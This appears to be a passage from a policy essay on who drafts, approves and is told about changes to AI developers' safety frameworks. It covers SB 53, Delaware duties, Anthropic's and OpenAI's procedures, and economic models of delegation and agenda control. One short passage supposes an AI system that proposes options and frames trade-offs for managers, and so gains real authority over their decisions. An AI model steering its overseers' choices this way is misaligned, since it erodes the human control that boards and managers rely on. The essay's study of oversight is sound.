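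The Accord is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the signatories and the White House announced no means of enforcing it; "morally binding" was Trump's description. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the text as saying that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". AP also notes that the companies already take some of the steps or had already promised to. This is partly true of the fourth layer for Anthropic and OpenAI, since each already has a board committee whose responsibilities include safety.

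On 3 December the White House announced a timetable (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor their models' alignment. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording for boards is softer. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the Accord.

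The auditors are due a month before the standards, and a committee could hold its first meeting before the standards exist. It could confirm that the company has formed a team and hired an auditor, but it would have no agreed way to judge whether the controls are any good. This may be unavoidable at a first meeting. If later meetings are the same, the committee will be checking only that the other layers exist.

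The statement, as CNA reports it, does not specify who will write the standards. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own, but the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices together. Either way, managers and safety staff will probably do the writing, so the directors on the committee would judge management by standards that management wrote or negotiated with managers at rival companies. One advantage of joint drafting is that a shared minimum weakens developers' frequent argument that strict rules at one company help its less careful competitors. But six companies that all have to agree may settle on whatever the most reluctant of them will accept.

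The Accord also leaves unclear whom the committee must be independent of. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, is both its chief executive and its board chair. A Meta committee would need some independence from him in both roles to be of much use. OpenAI's safety committee sits on the board of the foundation that controls the business, and the Accord refers to a company's own board, which may not cover that arrangement.

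### When breaking the framework breaks the law

SB 53 may have changed what directors owe under Delaware law without mentioning Delaware. It turns a breach of the framework from a business risk, which courts there seldom hold against directors, into a breach of law, which the Caremark duty covers. The argument has three steps:

1. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework violates California law.
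2. Directors must try in good faith to monitor whether their company obeys the law, especially where a violation could do the most damage.
3. So directors must monitor whether their company follows its safety framework.

The first step follows from the text of SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to do so. SB 53 is a California law, but that should not matter, since *Stone v. Ritter* concerned violations of federal law. An AI developer also could not easily call the subject marginal, because the catastrophic risks that a framework must address include a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

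The quarterly disclosures strengthen the argument because directors are most exposed to liability when they ignore a warning, and SB 53 ensures that warnings from staff reach them. The disclosures would probably also count among the papers given to directors, which shareholders can still ask to inspect after Delaware narrowed that right in 2025. A director who read that the company had skipped a required test and never asked about it would have difficulty defending her inaction.

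How much the law covers depends on which document it applies to. Anthropic and OpenAI both address their legal duties in documents separate from their best-known policies. SB 53 binds OpenAI to a promise in its Preparedness Framework if that promise is also part of the framework it publishes to comply with the law. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, breaking it may not be a violation. Directors therefore need to know which commitments are in the legal document, which lawyers may have good reasons to keep short.

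The penalties are another reason for doubt. A fine of one million dollars is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. A shareholder who sues directors on the company's behalf seeks to recover the company's losses, and a fine of that size would hardly justify the lawsuit. But the directors' duty to monitor does not depend on the size of the fine. If a breach of the framework led to a serious accident, the company's losses could be enormous, and the violation of SB 53 would help the shareholder show that the directors' failure was more than a bad business decision.

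The hardest problem for the argument is that management can loosen the framework before a model reaches its threshold. Suppose a framework requires the company to halt training when a model reaches some threshold, and the company's own rules don't require amendments to go to the board. On 1 March, early results suggest that the next model will reach the threshold. On 3 March, the chief executive changes "halt" to "strongly consider a halt". On 10 March, the model reaches the threshold, and managers meet to consider a halt but decide to continue training. SB 53 lets the company publish the new text and its justification as late as 2 April. It does not require the company to get the directors' consent or to tell them beforehand.

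It is uncertain whether the company broke the law on 10 March. The penalty applies to a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and the Act does not specify whether that means the version on the company's website or the version its managers have just adopted. A prosecutor could argue that a framework nobody outside the company has seen is not yet the published framework the law requires. The company could reply that the law expressly allows it 30 days to publish a change. After 2 April the question no longer arises, and a board that monitors only compliance will find nothing wrong.

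Loosening a framework is harder for a company that has signed the European Code. It must keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art", record how and why it changed the text, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. But the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, which it defines as what developers themselves accept as best at the time. A company that weakened its rules alone would fall behind that standard, but the standard itself could drop if most developers weakened their rules together.

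The argument thus supports a duty for directors to check whether the company follows its framework, but a weaker duty over what the framework says than many people would want. If directors discover that management rewrote a rule to avoid breaking it, that is itself a warning, and they would be unwise to assume the new wording settles the matter. But to learn of such a change in time to stop it, they need a right to approve amendments or to see them before they take effect, which SB 53 does not give them.

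## Who proposes, who approves and who is told

SB 53 leaves amendments to a safety framework to management, but some developers have chosen to give their boards a role. That role can be approval, consultation or notification, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the directors do nothing. If a change needs their approval, the old rule stays in force until they vote for the new one. If they must be consulted, management has to ask for their views before it decides, but can go ahead whatever they say. If they only have to be notified, management tells them after it has decided, so the new rule is already in force and stays in force unless they act.

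A Delaware board can reverse almost anything its managers decide, so directors who are only told about a change still have power over it. But whether the change needs their approval determines which side needs a majority. Suppose six directors split three to three over a proposal to weaken the rule on halting training. If the change needs board approval, it fails because it is one vote short. If management has already made the change and only told the board, the weaker rule stands, because the directors who want to reverse it are one vote short. A drawback of requiring approval is that it also slows down changes that make a framework stricter.

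Under Anthropic's rules, the board has one role for the framework's text, another for its interpretation and a third for the release of a model.

### What Anthropic's directors vote on

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the board doesn't act on a proposal, the policy stays as it is. The trustees can argue against a change but cannot block it. Anthropic also has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 would allow it to wait a month.

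If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the directors approved all five versions that took effect between February and July 2026, about 34 days apart on average. Few boards meet that often, so they probably gave some of the approvals between regular meetings. Some of the changes were points of interpretation that the RSO could arguably have settled alone, such as July's clarification of the threshold for automated research. The board had to approve that clarification because Anthropic wrote it into the policy.

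Much of what Anthropic plans to do, however, is outside the policy. Its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic shares the roadmap with directors, trustees and staff, but the policy does not require a vote on it. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower one simply because it has failed to reach it. Similarly, Anthropic may depart from the protections described in a Risk Report as long as it tracks noteworthy departures and reports them, usually in the next Risk Report. The board therefore approves the requirement for a roadmap and a report, then learns what management has put in them.

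The policy does not require the RSO to tell the board about judgment calls on what it means, some of which are major. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead depends on "clear evidence" about its competitors' progress. The policy does not assign anyone else to decide whether the evidence is clear, so the RSO presumably decides. Staff who think an interpretation breaks the policy can report it as noncompliance, and the board gets quarterly updates on such reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. Directors can therefore learn of a disputed interpretation, but only if someone reports it.

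The board is usually notified of decisions on models rather than asked to approve them. At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can proceed as planned. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

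"Promptly" refers to the report, which may come long after a model's release. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March and releases a stronger model on 20 March. If the new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks, which the directors can read like anyone else. But Anthropic has to send them the managers' decision and the internal criticism only for full Risk Reports, and the next one may not be due until 1 September. Directors may well hear more in practice, but the policy does not guarantee it.

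Until October 2024, Anthropic's board approved evaluations in advance. Version 2.0 of the policy ended this and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was still well short of a threshold. The tests kept changing, which made them difficult to approve, and Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance could also miss new risks or exaggerate the danger. These are sound reasons, but directors no longer approve tests before anyone knows which ones the next model will fail. They now receive the results together with an argument that management built after seeing them.

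### When rivals create the same danger

Some Risk Reports need more than the approval of Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve it. A company argues from marginal risk when it claims that its own models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other developers' models unavoidably pose.

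Suppose Company A's new model would create a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year if it were the only one of its kind. Three rivals already sell equally capable models with weaker protections, and together these create a 3% chance. Most people planning an attack would use one of those, so A's release raises the total only to 3.1%. The absolute risk of A's model is 1%, but its marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

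A has a real argument for going ahead, because holding back would make the world only slightly safer and would lose whatever good the model might do. But its three rivals can make the same calculation. Each may find that its own model adds little to the danger from the other three, and all four may go ahead. The total risk would then stay at 3.1%, although it would fall to zero if they all stopped. None of the four would see this from its own calculation.

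If Anthropic finds that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and it relies even partly on marginal risk, its procedure requires the Risk Report to cover four more topics: how its models and protections compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the trust get their vote only when marginal risk plays a "major role".

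Anthropic does not explain why the argument from marginal risk in particular needs their approval, but there are good reasons for it. In an ordinary Risk Report, managers claim that their safeguards keep the danger low, and specialists can test much of that claim. Managers who argue from marginal risk may concede that the danger is high and justify going ahead by pointing to what competitors are doing. Whether they are right depends on facts about other companies and on a moral judgment about adding to a risk that others have already created, and expertise in testing models helps little with either. A company under commercial pressure will also find this argument the easiest to believe.

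The rule's trigger is its weakness, because "partly" and "a major role" differ only in degree and the policy does not ask the board or the trust to decide which applies. If the RSO concludes that marginal risk played only a supporting role, the report follows the usual route and the directors hear about the decision afterwards. They would still receive the report and the internal feedback, so they could object that the decision had rested mainly on the comparison with rivals. But management would already have made the decision, and the directors would need a majority to reverse it.

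The rule also gives the trust more power over a single report than over the policy. The trustees can block a report that rests on marginal risk, but the board only has to consult them before changing the policy, so it could delete the rule against their wishes. Directors might hesitate to override a body that has the right to elect most of them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a rule on marginal risk, but it doesn't give directors a vote. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

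OpenAI leaves the decision to its managers but requires them to keep safeguards stronger than their rival's. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk sets no such minimum, but it doesn't leave the decision to management. A company could set a minimum and also give the decision to someone other than its managers.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the company's directors no vote on its text. Leadership decides on changes after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group, because OpenAI did not want it to be able to "filibuster".

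The framework names who reviews changes but not who writes them. In the original beta version, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the document and recommending changes in regular reports to the SAG. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

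The SAG does most of the interpretation of the framework and decides, in unclear cases, whether it covers a model. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The later steps depend on whether the model is covered. If the SAG decides that an update to an existing model is too small to count, the framework does not require staff to prepare a new Capabilities Report, so the board's committee would have no such report to request.

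OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations on releases, and leadership decides. OpenAI promises the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports. The full board may, "where necessary", reverse a decision or order a different course. A release goes ahead unless the directors intervene, so this arrangement is notification at most. It may be less, because visibility into processes does not guarantee notice of each decision.

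The board's power to reverse a decision is more useful for changes to a framework's text than for model releases. Directors who dislike an amendment can restore the old wording at their next meeting, and little may have happened in between. By the time they reverse a release, millions of people may have used the model. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anybody can copy them, so reversing the release achieves almost nothing.

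OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, is more explicit about amendments. The SAG, executive leadership or any of five named officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose an amendment. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI then presents material updates "for oversight" to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. The passage is headed "Update and approval process" but does not name an approver.

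Presenting an update for oversight probably does not mean asking for approval. OpenAI does not mention a vote, and if the committee listens and does nothing, the update presumably takes effect. The wording also leaves unclear whether the presentation comes before the update, which would make it close to consultation, or afterwards. Much also depends on who decides whether an update is "material", which the framework does not specify. The legal department seems most likely to make that decision.

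There are two reasons to be less sure of this. First, the public document only summarizes the framework that OpenAI maintains for the European Code, and the full version may name an approver, since the Code treats a framework as confirmed only when it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Second, an SSC that objected to an update could ask the foundation's board to use its power of reversal, so management would be unwise to ignore the objection. The Irish subsidiary's directors are in a weaker position because the parent company can normally replace them.

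OpenAI's directors have a firmer right to be told about changes to the legal document than about changes to the Preparedness Framework. This is a little odd, because OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the instruction to halt development at the Critical level appears only there.

A change of interpretation would not reach the board through either amendment procedure. In May, OpenAI wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework, as an example of its caution, that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. In August it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, but it did not classify the model as Critical until 1 September. Waiting may have been sensible while tests were still running, and the May passage described past practice without promising to repeat it. Still, OpenAI handled the same kind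 of doubt differently without amending either document.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that it announced in August. Most of the existing document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the company still used the April 2025 version to classify the model. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. In November, however, OpenAI described new procedures, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

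The rewrite is a good test of who controls the text, because it may decide what is enough to end a halt at the Critical level. Under the current rules, leadership can adopt it with or without hearing from the SAG, and the directors can object only by reversing the decision.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Other developers' frameworks give the board an even smaller role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each received 10% or less on oversight by a board committee, which means their frameworks mention it minimally, if at all.

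Google DeepMind has "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to its framework but does not identify them. They could be committees of Alphabet's board or groups of managers. Meta refers to a particular leadership team. Microsoft is more specific than the others about who is responsible for risk. It delegates authority to designated senior executives and subjects its framework to the company's wider governance procedures, including internal audit.

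Under Amazon's framework, when a model exceeds a critical threshold, the evaluation team must report this to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. All three are part of management, and the senior vice president runs the team that built the model. xAI's decision procedures are vague. The company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable", a commitment that Stelling and colleagues found heavily hedged.

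The directors of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon may do more than the frameworks show. All three are large listed companies with long-established board committees, and a short technical policy may not describe how those committees work. But a reader cannot tell from the frameworks whether each company's board must approve changes or would even hear about them.

The table collects the written rules. The last five rows use the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, and a dash means the answer is not in their main findings.

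| Framework | Who drafts and proposes changes | Who approves changes | Who is told | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Chief executive and RSO propose; drafter not named | Board, in consultation with the LTBT | Board and LTBT, after each Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO; also the board or the LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role |
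| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Drafter and proposer not named; SAG reviews | Leadership | SSC has "visibility" and can demand reports | Leadership; the board can reverse its decision |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | SAG, executive leadership or five named officers propose; legal department runs the process | Not named | SSC and the Irish board, about material updates | Not named; refers readers to the Preparedness Framework |
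| Google DeepMind | — | Unidentified "corporate governance bodies" review updates | — | — |
| Meta | — | — | — | A leadership team |
| Microsoft | — | — | — | Senior executives with delegated authority |
| Amazon | — | — | Three senior managers or lawyers, when a model exceeds a threshold | — |
| xAI | — | — | — | Nobody clearly named |

Any of these boards could also stop a release through its general authority over the company. The last column covers only the people the frameworks make responsible for stopping one.

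### Ninety per cent for two sentences

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For governance alone, Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, with a median of 20%.

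A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 75% on governance, compared with 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while methods for measuring AI risks may not exist yet. If so, the low governance scores largely reflect companies' choices, since a company can write down who approves its safety framework without waiting for a scientific advance.

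Two of the 65 criteria concern board-level oversight. The first is whether a board committee oversees risk. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. The second is whether there is an additional oversight body outside the board. Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the other ten scored zero.

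OpenAI's 90% score is based on the two sentences in the Preparedness Framework about the SSC's visibility and the board's power to reverse decisions. On the study's scale, 90% means comprehensive detail and an approach that appears complete, robust and mature, which two sentences can hardly provide. They do establish a power to intervene, and most of the other frameworks had nothing comparable. But they do not specify how often the committee meets, which reports it receives without asking, or when a reversal becomes "necessary".

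Naver earned the same score for a very different rule. Its framework gives the final decision to "the board (or the risk management committee)". If neither the board nor the committee acted, the model would not go ahead, whereas at OpenAI it would. The criterion is whether a board committee has oversight, so it does not distinguish a board that must approve a model from one that may reject it.

Anthropic's low score has a similar cause. It lost marks because it had no designated risk committee. The May 2025 version of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues assessed, already required the board to approve changes, and OpenAI's framework did not. OpenAI still scored higher, so the scores don't rank the two companies by how much power their directors have over the text.

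Names can mislead too. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", which consists of its general counsel and three other managers. The study correctly treated it as a management committee and gave it 90% under that heading. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.)

Scores of this kind measure what a company has put in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong private practices but a thin document will score badly, while one that ignores its impressive document will score well. Their example of a broken commitment is xAI, which promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the customary report on them. They also checked whether commitments were present but did not judge their quality.

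The method is more useful for following one company over time. A draft of xAI's framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. A reader who saw only the August version would have no reason to suspect the removal.

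Because the study's method counts only what is in the framework, a company can also raise its score by describing its board's powers more fully, without changing how it works. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, which the study had found it lacked, but version 3.4 of the policy does not mention the committee, so it would not raise Anthropic's score under the same method.

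## Why the drafter gains power over the decision

Anthropic's directors have to approve every change to its safety policy, but they may still have little influence over what it says. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in companies and legislatures, and they describe two ways the drafter of a proposal gains power over the people who approve it. The drafter may know more than they do. The drafter can also gain power by choosing which proposal comes to a vote, even when both sides are equally well informed.

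### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal has the right to decide, and an agent studies the options and recommends one. One of their examples is a board and its management.

Suppose a safety framework could be revised in several ways that all look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them. The board has probability E of finding out what the revisions would do, and the drafter has probability e. Each can raise its own probability by working harder. To the board, its own favourite revision is worth 1, the drafter's favourite is worth 0.6, and keeping the present text is worth 0. Some revisions are bad enough that neither side would pick a revision without knowing what it would do.

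An informed board chooses the revision it prefers, whatever the drafter recommends. If only the drafter is informed, the board accepts the recommendation, because a payoff of 0.6 is better than nothing and a guess might pick one of the bad revisions. If neither is informed, the framework stays as it is. The drafter's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, and the board's expected payoff is E + 0.6(1 − E)e, before subtracting its own time and effort.

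With E at 0.2 and e at 0.9, the drafter's choice prevails in 72% of cases, the board's in 20%, and the text stays the same in the other 8%. The board's expected payoff is 0.632. The directors vote on every change and could refuse any of them, but they adopt the drafter's choice in most cases because approval is their best option given how little they know when they vote.

How much the board loses from this depends on how far it disagrees with the drafter. If the drafter's favourite were worth 1 to the board, the board could expect a value of 0.92, but if it were worth only 0.1, the board could expect 0.272.

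Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that the agent's preferred option is no worse for the principal than doing nothing. That is doubtful for a safety framework, since a revision that suits management could easily be worse than the current text. They discuss a similar case in a footnote, where they note that if the agent has evidence the principal can verify, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful option. A board that cannot rank the possible revisions can therefore still demand proof that the proposed one is no worse than the current text.

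Aghion and Tirole also explain why a principal often knows little about an agent's proposal. A principal with too many decisions to supervise learns little about each. Urgency has a similar effect, and they note that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. An agent who expects the principal to dislike his plan may have a reason to submit it late, although lateness can make her suspicious. Adding directors doesn't necessarily help, because each may leave the reading to the others.

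The drafter has some control over E, the chance that the board becomes informed, because he decides how much to explain. Suppose his favourite revision is worth 1 to him, the board's favourite is worth 0.7 to him, and e, the chance that he has found his own favourite, is 0.9. If the board becomes informed, he gets 0.7. If it stays uninformed, he gets his own favourite whenever he has found it and can expect 0.9, so he does better by keeping quiet. He gains from educating the board only if its favourite is worth more than 0.9 to him. An expert drafter therefore has little reason to explain the options unless he and the board nearly agree.

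### The cost of close supervision

The directors could try to remedy this by studying the subject harder, but the drafter may then work less, because a well-informed board is more likely to overrule him and waste his effort. The table shows what happens if the board raises E from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Case | E | e | Drafter's choice prevails | Nothing changes | Value to the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
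| Light supervision | 0.2 | 0.9 | 72% | 8% | 0.632 |
| Closer supervision, drafter works slightly less | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% | 10% | 0.74 |
| Closer supervision, drafter works much less | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15% | 35% | 0.59 |

The extra supervision benefits the board only if e stays above 0.44, or somewhat higher once the directors count the value of their own time. In the last row, the board wins far more of its disagreements with the drafter but still ends up worse off, because in over a third of cases nobody finds a worthwhile revision. The board would do slightly better by letting a fully informed drafter decide everything, which would be worth 0.6.

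*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested the model in a laboratory game in which people earned money by finding and choosing projects. Depending on the version of the game, between 30% and 50% of those without the right to decide made no effort, although a little effort cost so little that making none was almost never their best choice. Those with the right to decide worked harder than the theory predicted. They were also reluctant to give up that right, and did so in only about 40% of the cases in which it would have earned them more.

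This suggests that the drop in the last row is possible, at least for some people. But the players had only money at stake, while safety researchers may care a great deal whether a framework is good. If a board often overruled them, they might keep working under it, or they might resign.

Aghion and Tirole do not extend their warning about supervision to cases where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or tax fraud. In these cases, more checking makes the agent behave better. Checking whether staff ran a required test before a release is supervision of this kind. A board can therefore check compliance with its framework as strictly as it likes without discouraging good drafting. It risks discouraging good drafting when it second-guesses open-ended work, such as deciding where to set a new threshold.

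A chief executive may also tell the board less if it supervises him closely. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005), sharing what he knows gets him better advice but also makes the board more likely to interfere. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board than with an independent one. The chief executive's dilemma disappears if different people advise and monitor him, as on the two-tier boards of some European countries. Adams and Ferreira think committees can achieve some of this separation on a single board.

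*Biased Boards* (2024) refines the argument. It concludes that a friendly board is best when the chief executive knows much more than the directors and they cannot commit in advance to how they will deal with him. If they can commit, or if he knows only a little more than they do, the paper favours a board biased against him. It mentions the OpenAI board's short-lived removal of its chief executive as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship. Directors of an AI company probably start out knowing much less than the chief executive. For them the practical lesson may be to announce early which findings would lead them to overrule management, so that managers have less to fear from reporting other findings.

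*The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2010) provides some evidence on real boards too. It studied large American companies from 1998 to 2006 and counted a board as monitoring intensively if most of its independent directors served on at least two of the audit, pay and nominating committees. These boards were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, and they overpaid executives less. But their companies made worse acquisitions, innovated less and had a lower market value relative to their assets.

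Faleye and colleagues did not measure safety, so their results are a poor guide to it. They attribute the lower innovation to chief executives who feel unsupported and prefer routine projects to risky ones. That is a loss to shareholders in most industries, but if the risky project is a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon, the board may want a little more caution. The warning about attention does carry over, since directors who spend their time on monitoring have less left for advice.

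### Take it or leave it

The second source of power is control over which proposal comes to a vote, and it works even when everyone is fully informed. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending, in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. The official might be a school superintendent who sincerely believes in education and wants to spend more than most voters do. If voters reject the proposal, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. When the fallback is no money for schools, voters will accept a budget much larger than the one they would have chosen.

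The same reasoning applies to a safety framework if strictness, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10, replaces spending. Here the board wants 7, the drafter wants 3, and the present rule is 9, which the directors think is so strict that it stops harmless work. If they dislike a rule more the further it is from 7, equally in both directions, they will accept anything from 5 to 9, since 5 is no further from 7 than the present rule is. The drafter knows this and offers 5. If the board could amend the proposal, it would change the 5 to a 7.

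| Present rule | What the board would accept | What the drafter proposes | Rule afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 to 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | Only 7 | Nothing | 7 |
| 4 | 4 to 10 | Nothing | 4 |
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 3 | 3 |

In the top three rows, a stricter old rule leads to a weaker new one, because directors who badly want to escape a rule will make larger concessions to replace it. An unworkably strict framework can therefore help people who want a lax one. In February 2026, Anthropic's board replaced the company's commitment to stop training. The board may have wanted exactly the text it approved, but if the directors had come to see the old commitment as untenable, they might have accepted something softer than they would have written themselves.

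Timing matters for the same reason. A halt to development costs a company more each week, so directors will accept a weaker replacement for the rule during a halt than they would have a year earlier. A drafter who waits until a model is about to cross a threshold brings the proposal to a board that is short of time and afraid of the halt that would follow if it refused.

When the present rule has a strictness of 4, the drafter gains by doing nothing. The board would like to tighten the rule to 7, but he prefers 4 to anything stricter, so he never sends a proposal and the directors never vote. Their right to approve changes doesn't help them here, so they have to raise the matter themselves.

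The last row shows the risk of having a safety framework lapse every year unless the board renews it. An expiry date forces a regular review, but if the alternative to renewal is no framework at all, the drafter can propose his own favourite, 3, and the board will accept it. Romer and Rosenthal made this argument about plans to have American government programmes justify their whole budgets from zero every few years. They thought the threat of a zero budget would strengthen the agencies when legislators wanted to keep their programmes.

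Their model covers a single vote in which the proposer knows what the voters will accept. Real boards meet repeatedly, so they can reject a 5 in the hope of a 6, and they may also be hard to predict. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) deals with a proposer who is unsure what the veto player will reject. He may then do best to offer a range of options, and the veto player often gets her first choice. Directors who reveal that they would accept a 5 lose this advantage.

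A proposer who controls the evidence as well as the agenda has even more power. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) model a proposer who decides how much the veto player learns before she votes. If he expects her to disagree with him enough, he reveals part of the truth, and a test with two possible results is enough to do this. In an AI company, the drafter might commission one pass-or-fail test of a safeguard and set the pass mark just high enough that a pass would persuade the directors to accept a weaker rule. The directors would learn something true, but less than from the full results.

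*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the concern to AI systems that advise managers, because a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve the decision. An AI model could gain the same kind of authority if a drafter asked it for three versions of a new threshold and sent the board the best one.

The right to amend a draft limits the drafter's power, but it has a drawback. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) offer an explanation for why the US House of Representatives often votes to forbid itself from amending a committee's bill. They argue that if the whole chamber can rewrite the bill, the committee has a reason to be vague about what it knows and less reason to study the subject. The chamber can therefore gain by limiting itself, provided that it and the committee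 do not disagree too sharply and that expertise is not too hard to acquire.

The right to amend is therefore worth a full 7 to a board only if the directors can tell which wording would produce a 7. If they can't, they may replace a competent 5 with something they wrongly believe is stricter. But where managers and directors disagree strongly about how much danger to accept, Gilligan and Krehbiel's condition isn't met, so the case for giving up amendments fails.

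### What is worth delegating

The case for letting management draft the framework is strong. Managers know more than the board and work faster, and they are more likely to look for better rules if they expect the board to adopt them. A board that wrote its own framework would lose most of these advantages and might set thresholds that nobody could test.

The argument against deferring to the drafter is that his knowledge does not give him the board's aims. Aghion and Tirole argue that a principal should delegate decisions that matter little to her but a lot to the agent, and decisions on which she can trust him. She should keep decisions that matter greatly to her and on which he is likely to choose badly from her point of view. For example, a division manager may buy his own supplies, but headquarters usually keeps control of long-term investments that affect the rest of the firm.

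By this standard, the board can delegate most of a safety framework. Directors have little reason to care which of two equally reliable cyber tests the staff use. But the large choices, such as how much risk to accept, matter a great deal to the board, and managers under commercial pressure may well make them differently than directors would. However, Aghion and Tirole also favour delegation where a decision is so new that the principal has no experience of it. Nearly everything about dangerous AI models is new, which strengthens the case for having specialists investigate the large choices, though not for having them make those choices.

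Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval but the principal can stop him later at some loss. OpenAI's board has roughly this power over releases. Suppose again that the board's favourite option is worth 1 and the drafter's 0.6. If the board loses 0.5 by reversing a decision, the directors will let the drafter's choice stand, because they would gain only 0.4 from the switch. They will step in only when they would gain more than 0.5. This preserves speed and initiative, but it lets management decide every dispute in which the board would gain less from a reversal than it would lose.

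A board can get a similar effect while keeping its right to approve if it becomes known for overruling management only on important matters. Drafters then have less reason to fear being overruled on routine work. Either way, the board needs to be able to take a decision back from management. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows that a principal who always delegates can be worse off when her agent becomes better informed. If she can choose each time whether to delegate or decide for herself, the agent's extra knowledge never makes her worse off.

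### When the drafter wants the stricter rule

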